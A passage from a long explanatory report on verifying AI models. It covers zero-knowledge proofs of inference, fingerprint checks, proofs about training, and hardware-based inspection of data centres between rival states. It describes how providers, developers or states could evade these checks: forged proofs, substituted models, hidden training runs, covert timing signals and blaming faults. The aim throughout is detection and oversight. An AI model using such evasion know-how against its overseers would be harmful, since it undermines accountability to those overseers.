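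If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published files. If they are secret, the customer sees only a short string, which could belong to a cheap model that the provider committed to from the start. The proofs then show that the same weights produced every answer, but not that the model is good. An auditor can test the model's quality, confirm that its weights match the same commitment, and publish the results.

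A provider can also substitute a different prompt. Most providers add their own standing instructions before the customer's question, and a model can behave very differently under different instructions. For the auditor's results to apply to the answers customers receive, the provider has to commit to these instructions as well as to the weights.

### Why the model needs whole numbers

AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

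A chip splits long sums among many small processors, and the order of the additions depends on the software and on how many other requests the chip is handling. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers on two runs. This usually doesn't change the answer, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then based on a different text.

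A proof needs a function that always gives the same output for the same inputs. Designers therefore replace the model with a version that uses only integers, which add up to the same total in any order. They round the weights and intermediate values to a few bits and look up the outputs of more complicated functions in tables.

Using integers causes another problem, because the equations in a proof hold only modulo a prime. Modulo 101, for example, 3 and 104 are equivalent. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and sums inside a large model can exceed a billion, so a dishonest prover might replace a correct value with one that differs by the prime. Solberg added limits to every equation to prevent this. He also tried forging proofs for a small test model, and one forgery changed every token the model generated. Sable rejected it, but would have accepted it if one of those limits had been looser.

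The integer version is a different model from the original and performs slightly worse. Solberg compared four versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion parameters. The table leaves out one, a second kind of 8-bit compression that scored about the same as the first. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Version | Same next token as the original | MMLU | GSM8K |
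|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary 8-bit compression | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Sable's integer version | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The scores fall less than the middle column might suggest, because many different tokens lead to the same answer. But behaviour can change in ways the scores don't reflect. The original version of another model, Qwen3-32B, began 92 of its 1,319 mathematics answers by thinking aloud, while the integer version did so 527 times. An auditor who had tested the original would not have seen this change. The developer should therefore have the auditor test the integer version and sell that same version.

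Solberg traced about a third of the gap in prediction quality on Qwen2.5 to the step that determines which earlier words are relevant, but he has not found the cause of the rest. Using more bits for that step would lengthen the proving time by an estimated 30% to 68%.

### How the cost fell

In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, which could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof took just over 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens. DeepProve, a later system, covers a whole generated reply, but Xia and colleagues list it only for models with 124 million and 270 million parameters.

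The largest models now take seconds per thousand tokens. The last column below is calculated from times that Xia and colleagues and Solberg report.

| System | Parameters used per token | Hardware | Seconds per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One A100 | 392 |
| DeepProve | 270 million | Ordinary processors | 698 |
| Attestable | 31 billion | One H100 | 19 |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 23 |
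| FlashProve | 16 billion, out of 400 billion | One H100 | 9 |

Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, which costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. The proof is 135 MiB, and a customer can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core, without a GPU or a copy of the weights. Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, but he has released the code and the scripts behind every measurement, so others can repeat the measurements.

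The speed figure from Attestable, a start-up, comes from the company's own blog. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company described the numbers as early test results, and Infobae notes that Attestable has not published its code. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm the speed.

Xia and colleagues warn that published performance figures in this field are not directly comparable. Part of the progress comes from better hardware, since Solberg's chip has 3.5 times as many cores as the one that ran zkLLM. Text length also matters, because a model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Sable took 253 seconds for four texts of 4,096 tokens each and 398 seconds for a single text of the same total length. Solberg's own results differ by a factor of 13 between models, even after dividing by the number of tokens and the number of parameters used for each token.

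Overhead figures also depend heavily on the test. Solberg reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But in his tests the model read thousands of tokens and wrote only 16, and writing a token takes much longer than reading one. His engine needs 1.3 seconds to read almost 4,100 tokens and then 37 milliseconds for each further token it writes. If 500 of the 4,096 tokens were part of the answer, running the model would take about 20 seconds and the proof would still take about 92, so the ratio would fall to about 5. The ratio would be much higher on a busy server, which writes many answers at once. Solberg also reports a ratio of about 90 against faster commercial-style software on the same test.

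Comparisons with older systems can also be misleading. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimated that earlier methods would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, or about 990 seconds per token. That is close to the 986 seconds zkLLM takes to commit to a model, so the estimate may have counted this one-time step for every token. Since zkLLM can cover 2,048 tokens in one pass, 23 days is probably a large overestimate.

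### FlashProve

Each Sable proof reveals some values calculated from the weights, so the proofs are not zero knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights themselves. That makes Sable unsuitable for companies that keep their models secret.

Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Its proofs hide the model's weights but not its architecture. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model from Meta that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.8 MB and that anyone can check it in about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor.

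The provider first commits to the weights, which takes 39 minutes. To keep the weights hidden, it has to make a new commitment after about 16 million requests. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. FlashProve also handles requests in batches of 24, and each batch takes 223 seconds, so a customer would wait almost four minutes for the proof.

FlashProve is fast, but it leaves much about each answer unproven. According to Solberg, a proof by default covers a single token, the one the model rates most likely to follow the given text. Another setting covers every token in a stored answer, but it also accepts some tokens that the model didn't rate most likely. If such a rule accepted either of the two most likely tokens at each position, a dishonest provider could choose among 2¹⁰⁰ versions of a 100-token answer. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling,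 and an answer that the provider cuts short still passes. Sable covers the sampling and the stopping rule.

A provider that wants to keep using its normal software can hardly avoid a looser rule. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared 192 answers written with ordinary floating-point arithmetic against the integer model's choices, and none matched at every token. This is expected, given the disagreement rate of 6.8% per token that Solberg cites for one set of texts. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token answer would match completely less than once in a thousand times.

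FlashProve works only with texts of 1,024 tokens and models that, like Llama 4 Maverick, use a fraction of their parameters for each token. Infobae reports that the time a proof takes could reveal something about the model's weights, a leak that Anthropic left to address later.

The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the protocol is sound and zero knowledge. This check guards against the kind of error that went unnoticed in Zcash for four years. But Help Net Security reports that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the working code are separate versions, and Anthropic doesn't promise that they match. Ticong describes the code as an unmaintained research project, and Anthropic has not announced any plan to use it for Claude.

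Song (2026), an independent researcher, claims in *FlashProve-Next* to have removed the need for an integer model. His method allows each operation a small rounding error and proves that the provider stayed within it. In nearly four million checks across five models, it never rejected an honest calculation. The more important question is how far a dishonest provider could shift an answer by using the full permitted error in thousands of operations at once. The claim is best treated as unconfirmed until other people have examined the method.

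### Proving only some of the answers

Proofs for a million requests a day would cost $64,000 a day at 6.4 cents each, which few customers would pay. To avoid proving every answer, the provider can sign each one when it sends it, and the customer can then pick a few at random and demand proofs. Because the integer model always gives the same output for the same inputs, the provider can produce a proof days later.

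If the provider substitutes a cheaper model on 1% of requests, 459 random checks have a 99% chance of catching it at least once and cost about $29. A provider that wants to save money has to cheat often, so a small sample is enough to detect it. But random checks would almost certainly miss someone who alters one particular answer, such as a piece of code for a bank.

### Checking without a proof

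If a model uses integer arithmetic and its weights are public, anyone with a suitable GPU can check an answer by running the model again and seeing whether the results match exactly. This takes far less computing than a proof, and since Sable currently suits only open models, many of its potential users could do this instead. A proof is worth the extra computing when the person checking has no GPU, or when a great many people want to check the same answer.

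Two servers can also check each other. If their answers differ, a referee asks both for a hash of their state halfway through the calculation. If the hashes match, the disagreement lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed part in this way. For a calculation of a billion steps, it takes about 30 questions to find the first disputed step, and the referee has to repeat only that step. Xia and colleagues note that this works as long as one of the servers is honest. But both servers need the weights and must use arithmetic that gives identical results.

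Repeating the work also takes at least as much computation as doing it the first time. *VeriLLM* (2025) points out that if checkers almost never find anything wrong, they can save money by approving answers without looking. A customer can test for this by occasionally sending a checker a deliberately wrong answer.

With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, a checker has to decide whether a small difference comes from rounding or fraud. In TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, the provider records a fingerprint of the model's internal values while the model generates the answer. The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and tests whether the values match the fingerprint closely enough. This takes less time than generating the answer, because a model can read a finished text faster than it can write one. The fingerprints take 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about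 33 kilobytes for 4,096 tokens, which is about 1/4,000 the size of a Sable proof.

Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in their tests and never raised a false alarm, even when the provider and the checker used different chips. But a limited test can't rule out rare errors. After 3,000 honest answers without a false alarm, for example, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be one in a thousand, or a thousand false accusations for every million honest answers checked.

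These tests also used changes that the researchers chose themselves. A provider could instead write the answer with a cheaper model, then run the text through the real model once to get a genuine fingerprint. To catch this, the checker has to test whether the real model would have produced those words.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues designed such a test, called Token-DiFR, which compares the provider's tokens with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model. Suppose an honest provider's tokens differ from those predictions 1% of the time because of rounding, while a compressed model's tokens differ 10% of the time. In a 300-token answer, the checker would expect 3 differences from the honest provider and 30 from the compressed model, so the two would be easy to tell apart. A forger who changed only two or three tokens would be much harder to catch, because those differences could easily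 be due to rounding. An exact proof would fail the check if even one token were wrong.

All these methods require the checker to have the weights. If the model is secret, the developer would have to give the weights to an auditor or let the auditor run the check inside an enclave, and either option brings back the trust that the proof was meant to remove. Ong and colleagues describe SVIP, an attempt to avoid this in which the checker uses a small substitute model and a secret value. But a trusted third party has to retrain the substitute regularly, and a provider might learn the secret by signing up as a customer.

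### Proving a benchmark score

The same methods can prove how well a model does on a test. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses the questions, and the developer proves that the committed model reaches a certain score on them. A customer can then check that the tested model produced their answer just by comparing the commitment in this proof with the one in the proof for their answer.

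The closest existing system Xia and colleagues list is zkLLMPoT, which certifies that a committed model reaches a claimed result on inputs an auditor has chosen. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one text of 512 tokens takes 131 seconds on an A100, and that covers only some of the model's operations. At this rate, the 14,042 questions in MMLU would take one chip three weeks, even if each question fit in one such text.

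Sable could probably do the job faster, though nobody appears to have used it for this. An MMLU question with five worked examples is about 700 tokens, so the whole test comes to nearly 10 million tokens. If each token took as long to prove as in Solberg's fastest run with Qwen2.5-32B, the proof would take about 42 hours on one chip and cost about $105.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score inside a proof, because a few equations can compare the model's choice with the right letter. Scoring a free-form answer takes judgement, as it did in the Gemini test. The developer could run a second model as the judge and prove its calculations too, but the auditor would still have to trust the judge model's scores.

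A proof of this kind protects the developer's secrets but not the auditor's, because the developer sees every question when it runs the model. An enclave can protect both. With a proof, the auditor can use secret questions only once, and should hand them over only after the developer has committed to the weights. The auditor could use a public benchmark instead, but the developer may have trained the model on its questions before making that commitment, and the proof of the resulting high score would still be valid.

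## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

A proof that a model scored well on a benchmark is valid even if the developer trained the model on the benchmark's questions. To rule this out, an auditor needs evidence about the training itself. The auditor might also want the developer to show that it used the data it declared, or that it left out certain data, such as pirated books or instructions for growing pathogens. The developer might also have to show that it kept the computing used for training under a legal limit, or that it carried out a required safety procedure, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

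Tests of the finished model answer few of these questions. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that such tests can't reliably confirm or refute that a model trained on a particular document. A model may complete a famous passage because it trained on the book, or on hundreds of reviews that quoted the passage. The developer therefore has to collect evidence during training.

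### Recording a training run

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and predicts *y* as *w* times *x*. The weight starts at 1, and the first example is *x* = 2, *y* = 6. The model predicts 2, which is 4 too low. The gradient, which measures how the squared error changes with the weight, is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.8, from 1 to 1.8. A second example, *x* = 1 and *y* = 5, then moves it to 2.12. If the two examples are used in the opposite order, the weight ends at 2.04.

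Repeating the training therefore requires the starting weights, the data, the order of the data and the rule for each step. *OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme that records Merkle roots of the starting model and the dataset on a blockchain before training begins, and lets checkers work out which examples belong to each step.

The starting weights matter because a developer could begin an innocent-looking run from a model it had already trained on forbidden data. An overseer can prevent this by requiring random starting weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a way for the developer to commit to the random seed in advance, so that it can't pick a convenient one afterwards.

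The developer can also keep a ledger during training. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes one in which each entry lists the documents used in a step and the model's latest test results, with a commitment to the new weights. A chain of hashes links the entries. An auditor later checks that the list of documents matches its commitment, that the chain is unbroken, that the first and last weights are correct, and that the recorded results are consistent. None of these checks repeats any training, so a dishonest developer could pass them all with a carefully invented ledger. The ledger also commits to document IDs, so the developer could change a document's text and keep its ID unless the ID is a hash of the text.

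### Claims about what did not happen

A developer can prove that its dataset doesn't contain a certain file. To do this, it sorts the hashes of its documents before it builds the Merkle tree. If the file's hash would fall between the fifth and sixth entries, for example, the developer shows that those two are next to each other. But adding a single space to the file gives it a new hash, so this proof rules out only exact copies.

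Proving that no other training took place is much harder, because a commitment covers only the run the developer chose to record. The developer could secretly train a second model on the forbidden documents, have it write new text, and add that text to the declared dataset, and every recorded step would still be genuine.

Limits on computing have the same problem. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer could prove that this run stayed under a limit of 10²⁵ operations without disclosing another run of the same size.

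Certificate Transparency avoids this difficulty because browsers reject unlogged certificates. Customers could similarly refuse answers from models whose training nobody has verified. But a developer could still use a secret model for its own research or for cyberattacks.

### Why training costs more to prove

To prove that an answer came from a particular model, the developer has to prove that it ran the model forwards. For a training step, it must also prove that it calculated the gradients, working backwards through every layer, and updated the weights correctly. Each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the proofs must form an unbroken chain. If one step were missing, the developer could swap in a different model at that point.

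Whole-number arithmetic also causes more trouble in training. If the smallest unit is 1/65,536, a change of 0.000005 to a weight is rounded to zero, and the model may stop learning. And when training changes all the weights, the developer has to commit to them again after every step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds to prove one step for an image model with only 10 million parameters.

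Researchers have therefore concentrated on LoRA, a form of training that adapts a finished model and takes less computation. LoRA trains two narrow matrices and adds their product to the original weights, which stay fixed during training. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, the two narrow matrices might hold 65,536 numbers in total.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first system to prove such steps for large language models. The system is now called VeriLoRA. Proving one step on a single example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Making the commitments took another 156 and 554 seconds, respectively. Anyone can check the result in under four seconds. With commitments included, proving fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, one at a time, would take 32 days for the smaller model and 93 days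 for the larger one. Once training is over, many chips can prove different steps at the same time, which shortens the wait without reducing the total cost.

Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about a thousand times that of the plain step. When they ran VeriLoRA themselves on a model with 7 billion parameters, they measured ratios of 5,000 to 11,100, highest for the longest texts. The highest ratio implies that the plain step took 0.023 seconds, but an A100 at peak speed would need about 0.18 seconds for a full step of that size. They may have timed only part of the model, so the higher ratios are hard to interpret.

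Akgül and colleagues report only 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step with texts of 2,048 tokens. They also combine the proofs for all steps into one certificate of 4 to 6 MB. But according to Xia and colleagues, the paper doesn't give the model's size, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from a better method. Even at 16.8 seconds per text, a trillion tokens would take about 260 years on the same machine, and developers of large models train on more than that.

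The certificate can also cover rules about the data. The developer labels each source with its licence, and the proof shows that the training stayed within a quota for each source. But a developer could mark a pirated book as licensed before committing to it. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, found that nobody had yet made the whole process verifiable, from raw data to finished answers. One gap was the stage where developers select and clean their data.

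### Proving the result instead

Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, proves how the finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training steps. As in the proof of a benchmark score described earlier, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then reveals a set of texts, and the developer proves how the model performs on them. Before the developer commits, the auditor sets the measure of performance and a range of acceptable results.

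The usual measure is the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 50% gives 0.69. Liang and colleagues cite a case where further training on biomedical text reduced the average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, which corresponds to a rise in the typical probability from 27% to 37%. A developer that had committed to both the old and new weights could prove an improvement like this. But the same kind of training also raised the loss on general text from 1.19 to 1.63, and an auditor who tested only biomedical text would miss this.

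The proof covers a single run of the finished model, so it takes the same time whether training took a thousand steps or a million. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, it takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds, plus a few minutes to commit to the weights once. These estimates are sums of timings for separate operations on made-up numbers, so a complete proof may take longer.

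A zkLLMPoT proof does not show how a model's weights were produced, even though "PoT" stands for "proof of training". A developer could produce an equally valid proof after training on pirated books, exceeding a computing limit or stealing the weights from a rival. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against treating the proof as a guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

If a regulator wants to know whether safety training taught a model to refuse dangerous requests, measuring its refusals is more direct than checking that the training took place. The system can also measure the model's loss on a particular document. An unusually low loss suggests that the model trained on that document, but as with the famous passage, this is only a hint.

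### Commit first, answer questions later

ZkAudit, which Suppakit Waiwitlikhit, Ion Stoica and colleagues published in 2024, links a model to its training data. In the first stage, the developer commits to the dataset and the final weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. In the second, an auditor writes a question about the data or the model as a program. The developer runs the program and publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct.

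The auditor can choose the question after training. Years later, a photographer could ask whether any image in the dataset closely resembles one of hers, and the developer could answer without revealing the other images. This check catches altered copies that comparing hashes would miss, but someone has to decide how similar two images must be to count as a match.

Proving the training takes most of the computation. Liang and colleagues list ZkAudit's proving time as 328 seconds per training step for an image model with 3.5 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has. Without that proof, the developer's answers would still be true of the committed dataset, but the developer might have trained the model on a different one.

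### Checking a sample of the steps

Repeating some of the training takes less computation than proving all of it. In proof-of-learning, a scheme from 2021, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights and records the data it used between saves. An auditor picks a few of these intervals, repeats the training and compares the results with the saved weights. Because different chips round differently, the auditor has to accept small discrepancies. Other researchers later found ways to forge evidence that would pass.

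Choi and colleagues added further checks, which in their experiments caught every forgery method known from that research. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts it unusually well, and one check uses this effect. If the developer claims to have trained on certain documents between two saved copies of the model, the loss on those documents should dip in the later copy. The auditor can test this without repeating any training.

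*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, which is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they can't see. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. During training, the company stores the values that enter and leave each block and sends the customer hashes of those values. Later, the customer picks some blocks, and an enclave recalculates them from the stored values. The company has to send the hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will pick.

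Jin and colleagues measured the overhead of this record-keeping for two language models and two image models. The figures are for 2,048 training examples, and the ranges cover different block sizes.

| Model | Normal training time | Extra time with AFTUNE | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (language) | 115 seconds | 11–28% | 179–304 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B (language) | 63 seconds | 18–36% | 131–201 GB |
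| DINOv2-Giant (images) | 24 seconds | 25–83% | 10–35 GB |
| ViT-Large (images) | 7 seconds | 26–71% | 2–7 GB |

This takes far less computation than a proof, but storing a million examples for the Qwen model would take 87 to 148 terabytes. Checking one of the model's blocks takes the enclave another 30 to 122 seconds.

If the company cheats in 100 out of 1,000 blocks, ten random checks have a 65% chance of catching it. As with sampled answers, they will probably miss a single altered block, but the customer can improve the odds by choosing blocks according to the kind of cheating it is worried about. For example, to find out whether the company secretly added extra data, the customer can check the first few layers, where data enters the model, at every step.

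An overseer would have a harder job than AFTUNE's customers, who know what the training data should be because they supply it. The overseer would also have to trust the enclave. Xia and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead give a zero-knowledge proof for each sampled block, but they leave open how much data the developer would have to store and how many blocks an auditor should sample.

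### Snapshots on the chips

All these schemes start from records the developer decides to make. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposed getting some of the evidence from the chips instead. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later collect snapshots from a random selection of chips, and the developer would have to match each one to a declared training run.

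For every declared run, the developer would keep the code, the data in the order it was used, and regular copies of the weights. Inspectors would repeat parts of the run on a separate group of computers. The developer would first make sure that these computers couldn't send anything out or keep any data afterwards, so the inspectors would learn whether the run followed the rules without seeing the weights or the data.

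Inspectors could sample snapshots from a known set of chips to test whether they all belong to declared runs. They would no longer need proof that no other run took place anywhere. If a developer with 100,000 chips used 1,000 of them for a secret run, inspectors who examined 500 chips at random would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one that took part. The chips would have to save snapshots often enough to catch a short run, and the inspectors would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips' software.

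The inspectors would also need a complete list of chips, since a developer could secretly train a model on unlisted chips. Shavit therefore proposed monitoring the chip supply too, so that nobody could build up a large stock unnoticed. Inspectors would still need a way to list the chips that developers already own, and a government that wanted to cheat could hide a whole data centre.

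## Can rival states check each other's AI computing without a trusted inspector?

Shavit's inspectors would have to trust the software that saves the snapshots on each chip, and rival states can't easily do that. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training more powerful models for a time, and to run only models on an agreed list. Neither country would trust chips designed by the other to report on its data centres. Each would also want to protect secrets such as model weights, customers' data and its army's questions to the models. An inspector who could read all of this could do as much harm as a spy, and the two countries would struggle to find a third country that both trusted with it.

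### From an open letter to Shenzhen

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that such tools would let the US and China slow down without naively trusting each other. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds these tools, so it has an interest in their adoption.

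In September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover ways to test advanced models. After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this promise, and that President Trump opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

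These announcements set no limit on AI development, so inspectors have nothing to check yet. But states may refuse to accept limits until they know how to check them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state that holds back alone could fall behind its rival. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives a precedent from the end of the Cold War, when new ways to verify missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

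The promise from Shenzhen would be among the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious work. They think states could verify rules for data centres within that time.

### Recording everything and revealing very little

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that two hostile states could add to their existing AI chips to check each other's data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute hosts the paper, which is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to point out mistakes in it. Cankaya assumes that each government colludes with all its companies and has some of the best hackers in the world.

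Suppose American verifiers are checking a Chinese data centre, while Chinese verifiers check American ones in the same way.

1. Engineers put a network tap, a simple device that copies traffic, on every link between a group of AI servers and the outside. Prompts, answers, files and everything else pass through it.
2. The tap cuts the traffic into pieces and hashes each piece without interpreting it. Nobody can load new programs onto the tap, which leaves hackers little to attack.
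3. The hashes leave the building, and both the Chinese operator and the American verifier store them.
4. The operator keeps the traffic itself, with a list of which hashes belong to which task. It also recomputes the hashes to make sure the tap has sent nothing else.
5. Days or years later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre.
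6. These computers check the data against the hashes and repeat the recorded computation to see if it gives the recorded answer. They then look for violations, such as a model that isn't on the agreed list.
7. If the computers all agree, they release a short verdict, which may contain only the hashes that passed.

An operator that secretly trained a model would have to pass off the traffic as something else, such as answers to customers. When the sealed computers ran the declared model on the declared prompts, their answers wouldn't match the recorded traffic. The operator couldn't then rewrite its records, because the verifier would already have the hashes. The verifier can also re-examine old records with better software, which could catch cheating that earlier checks missed.

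To deal with the rounding differences between AI chips, Cankaya would have the operator record the type of chip, the software versions, how it split the model among chips, and how many requests it handled together. Other computers can then add the numbers in the same order. Cankaya has shown this for a model with 4 billion parameters, using software he hasn't yet optimised for speed.

The system suits a data centre that only answers prompts, because text takes up little bandwidth. If the agreement allowed some training, the taps would have to cover the much faster links between chips, or engineers would have to treat a whole training cluster as one group.

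### Whose computers, and whose cables?

The sealed environment contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party. Their owners build them with different parts and software. The United States relies on its own set to block a false pass, so it doesn't have to trust the Chinese one.

China worries that the American computers could leak the secrets they see. It can compare every message they send with the output of its own computers, but a message with the right content could still carry a hidden signal in its timing or in slight changes to the light that transmits it. A Chinese gateway therefore reads each message and resends it with a different laser, at times that China chooses. The Americans might then suspect the gateway of changing the verdict, so a cable carries a copy of the outgoing message back to their computers.

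An optical splitter makes the copies. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses two glass fibres so that light from one also enters the other. A splitter contains no chip, and either side can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory. Splitters, one-way links and enclosures are the only parts that both sides must be able to inspect.

The American computers also need fast AI chips to repeat the computations, and such chips are too complicated to secure fully. Cankaya proposes that a much simpler American device give a chip the inputs but not the answer that China recorded. Without that answer, the chip can produce a match only by doing the calculation.

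Each country could also try to bypass the equipment by sending data over power lines or by radio. China would need to move a lot of data this way to benefit. At 1,000 bits per second, exporting a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 250 years. Cankaya therefore thinks it is enough to keep leaks around the main servers below that rate. The sealed environment needs much tighter protection, because even a few bits about a military secret could be useful to the Americans.

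### What nuclear inspectors could not build

A simpler design would use one device that both sides trust. Nuclear scientists have tried for three decades to build one for checking warheads, because a warhead's radiation can confirm that it is real but can also reveal how it works. Their solution, called an information barrier, is a sealed device that analyses the radiation and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. One such device, CIVET, runs jointly developed software on simple hardware.

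According to Cankaya, this research never produced mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely minimal chips. A review he cites found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. In one experiment, researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of certain impurities in the silicon. This added no parts and left the layout the same, so the sabotage was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

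Nuclear verification shows that hostile states can check each other, and Amodo presents it as a model for AI. But the 1987 treaty covered missiles, which inspectors can see and count. A data centre full of permitted chips is more like a warhead, because an inspector can stand next to it without learning what the chips are computing.

### A cheat who fears getting caught

Cankaya's system assumes a covert adversary, which will break the protocol in any way that helps it, but only if it is unlikely to get caught. The system therefore doesn't have to stop every violation. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced the covert adversary as a middle case between passive and active dishonesty.

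Suppose a secret project would be worth $10 billion to a state, and getting caught would cost it $50 billion in sanctions and lost trade. The project stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds 20%. If 1% of the state's records were false, a verifier who checked 23 at random would have a better than 20% chance of finding a false one. With 300 checks, the chance would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95.1%.

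| Random checks | Chance of finding a false record if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

These numbers are the same whether the operator has a million records or a trillion, which keeps the checks practical. They apply only if checking a false record always reveals that it is false. If it does so only half the time, the verifier needs about 600 checks instead of 300.

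A small percentage of a large fleet's work can still be a lot of computing. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips handling 17 billion requests a day. One tenth of a percent of that is 17 million requests, or the work of about 200 chips. That much computing is far too little to train a leading model, but it could be plenty for a campaign of cyberattacks.

Deterrence also depends on the penalty. If a government believes the first country to build a much more powerful AI will dominate the other, it may value success more than it fears any sanctions. Its rival may also only be able to punish it by leaving the agreement and racing to build such an AI too. The verifier would then need to catch violations early enough to respond, so it couldn't leave records unchecked for years.

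### False alarms and convenient faults

When a repeated computation doesn't match the recorded answer, the operator may have cheated, but a cosmic ray may also have flipped a bit. Suppose one honest check in 10,000 fails by accident. A verifier making 300 checks a day would then see about 11 false alarms a year. A state that falsified 1% of its records would cause about three more alarms a day, too many to pass as accidents. A state that falsified 0.01% would only raise the yearly total to about 22. The verifier might need many months to be confident that anything had changed, and the operator could blame each failure on the equipment.

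More checks would reveal the difference sooner, but they would also produce more false alarms to investigate. If the verifier treats every alarm as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants both sides to measure the normal rate of faults beforehand and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of error or malice. He leaves the details open because they are partly political, but they matter because an operator has to reveal more of its secrets at each stage to show that it did not cheat.

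The verifier can exploit faults too. The Americans could program their computers to disagree with the others whenever a record mentioned a certain submarine. No verdict would leave the building, but the Americans could infer from its absence that the record mentioned the submarine. Cankaya proposes a fixed allowance of faults, with an investigation if the American computers exceed it.

### Computers that nobody declared

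A verifier can't tap the network of a data centre it doesn't know about, so Cankaya's design also needs a way to find hidden computers. Baker and colleagues treat finding them as a separate task from checking declared work, and propose six layers of evidence. They limit the problem to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, since smaller ones are harder to find and tend to matter less.

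| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | AI chips keep traces of what they do for confidential analysis | Each side has to trust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Nobody has solved all the technical problems |
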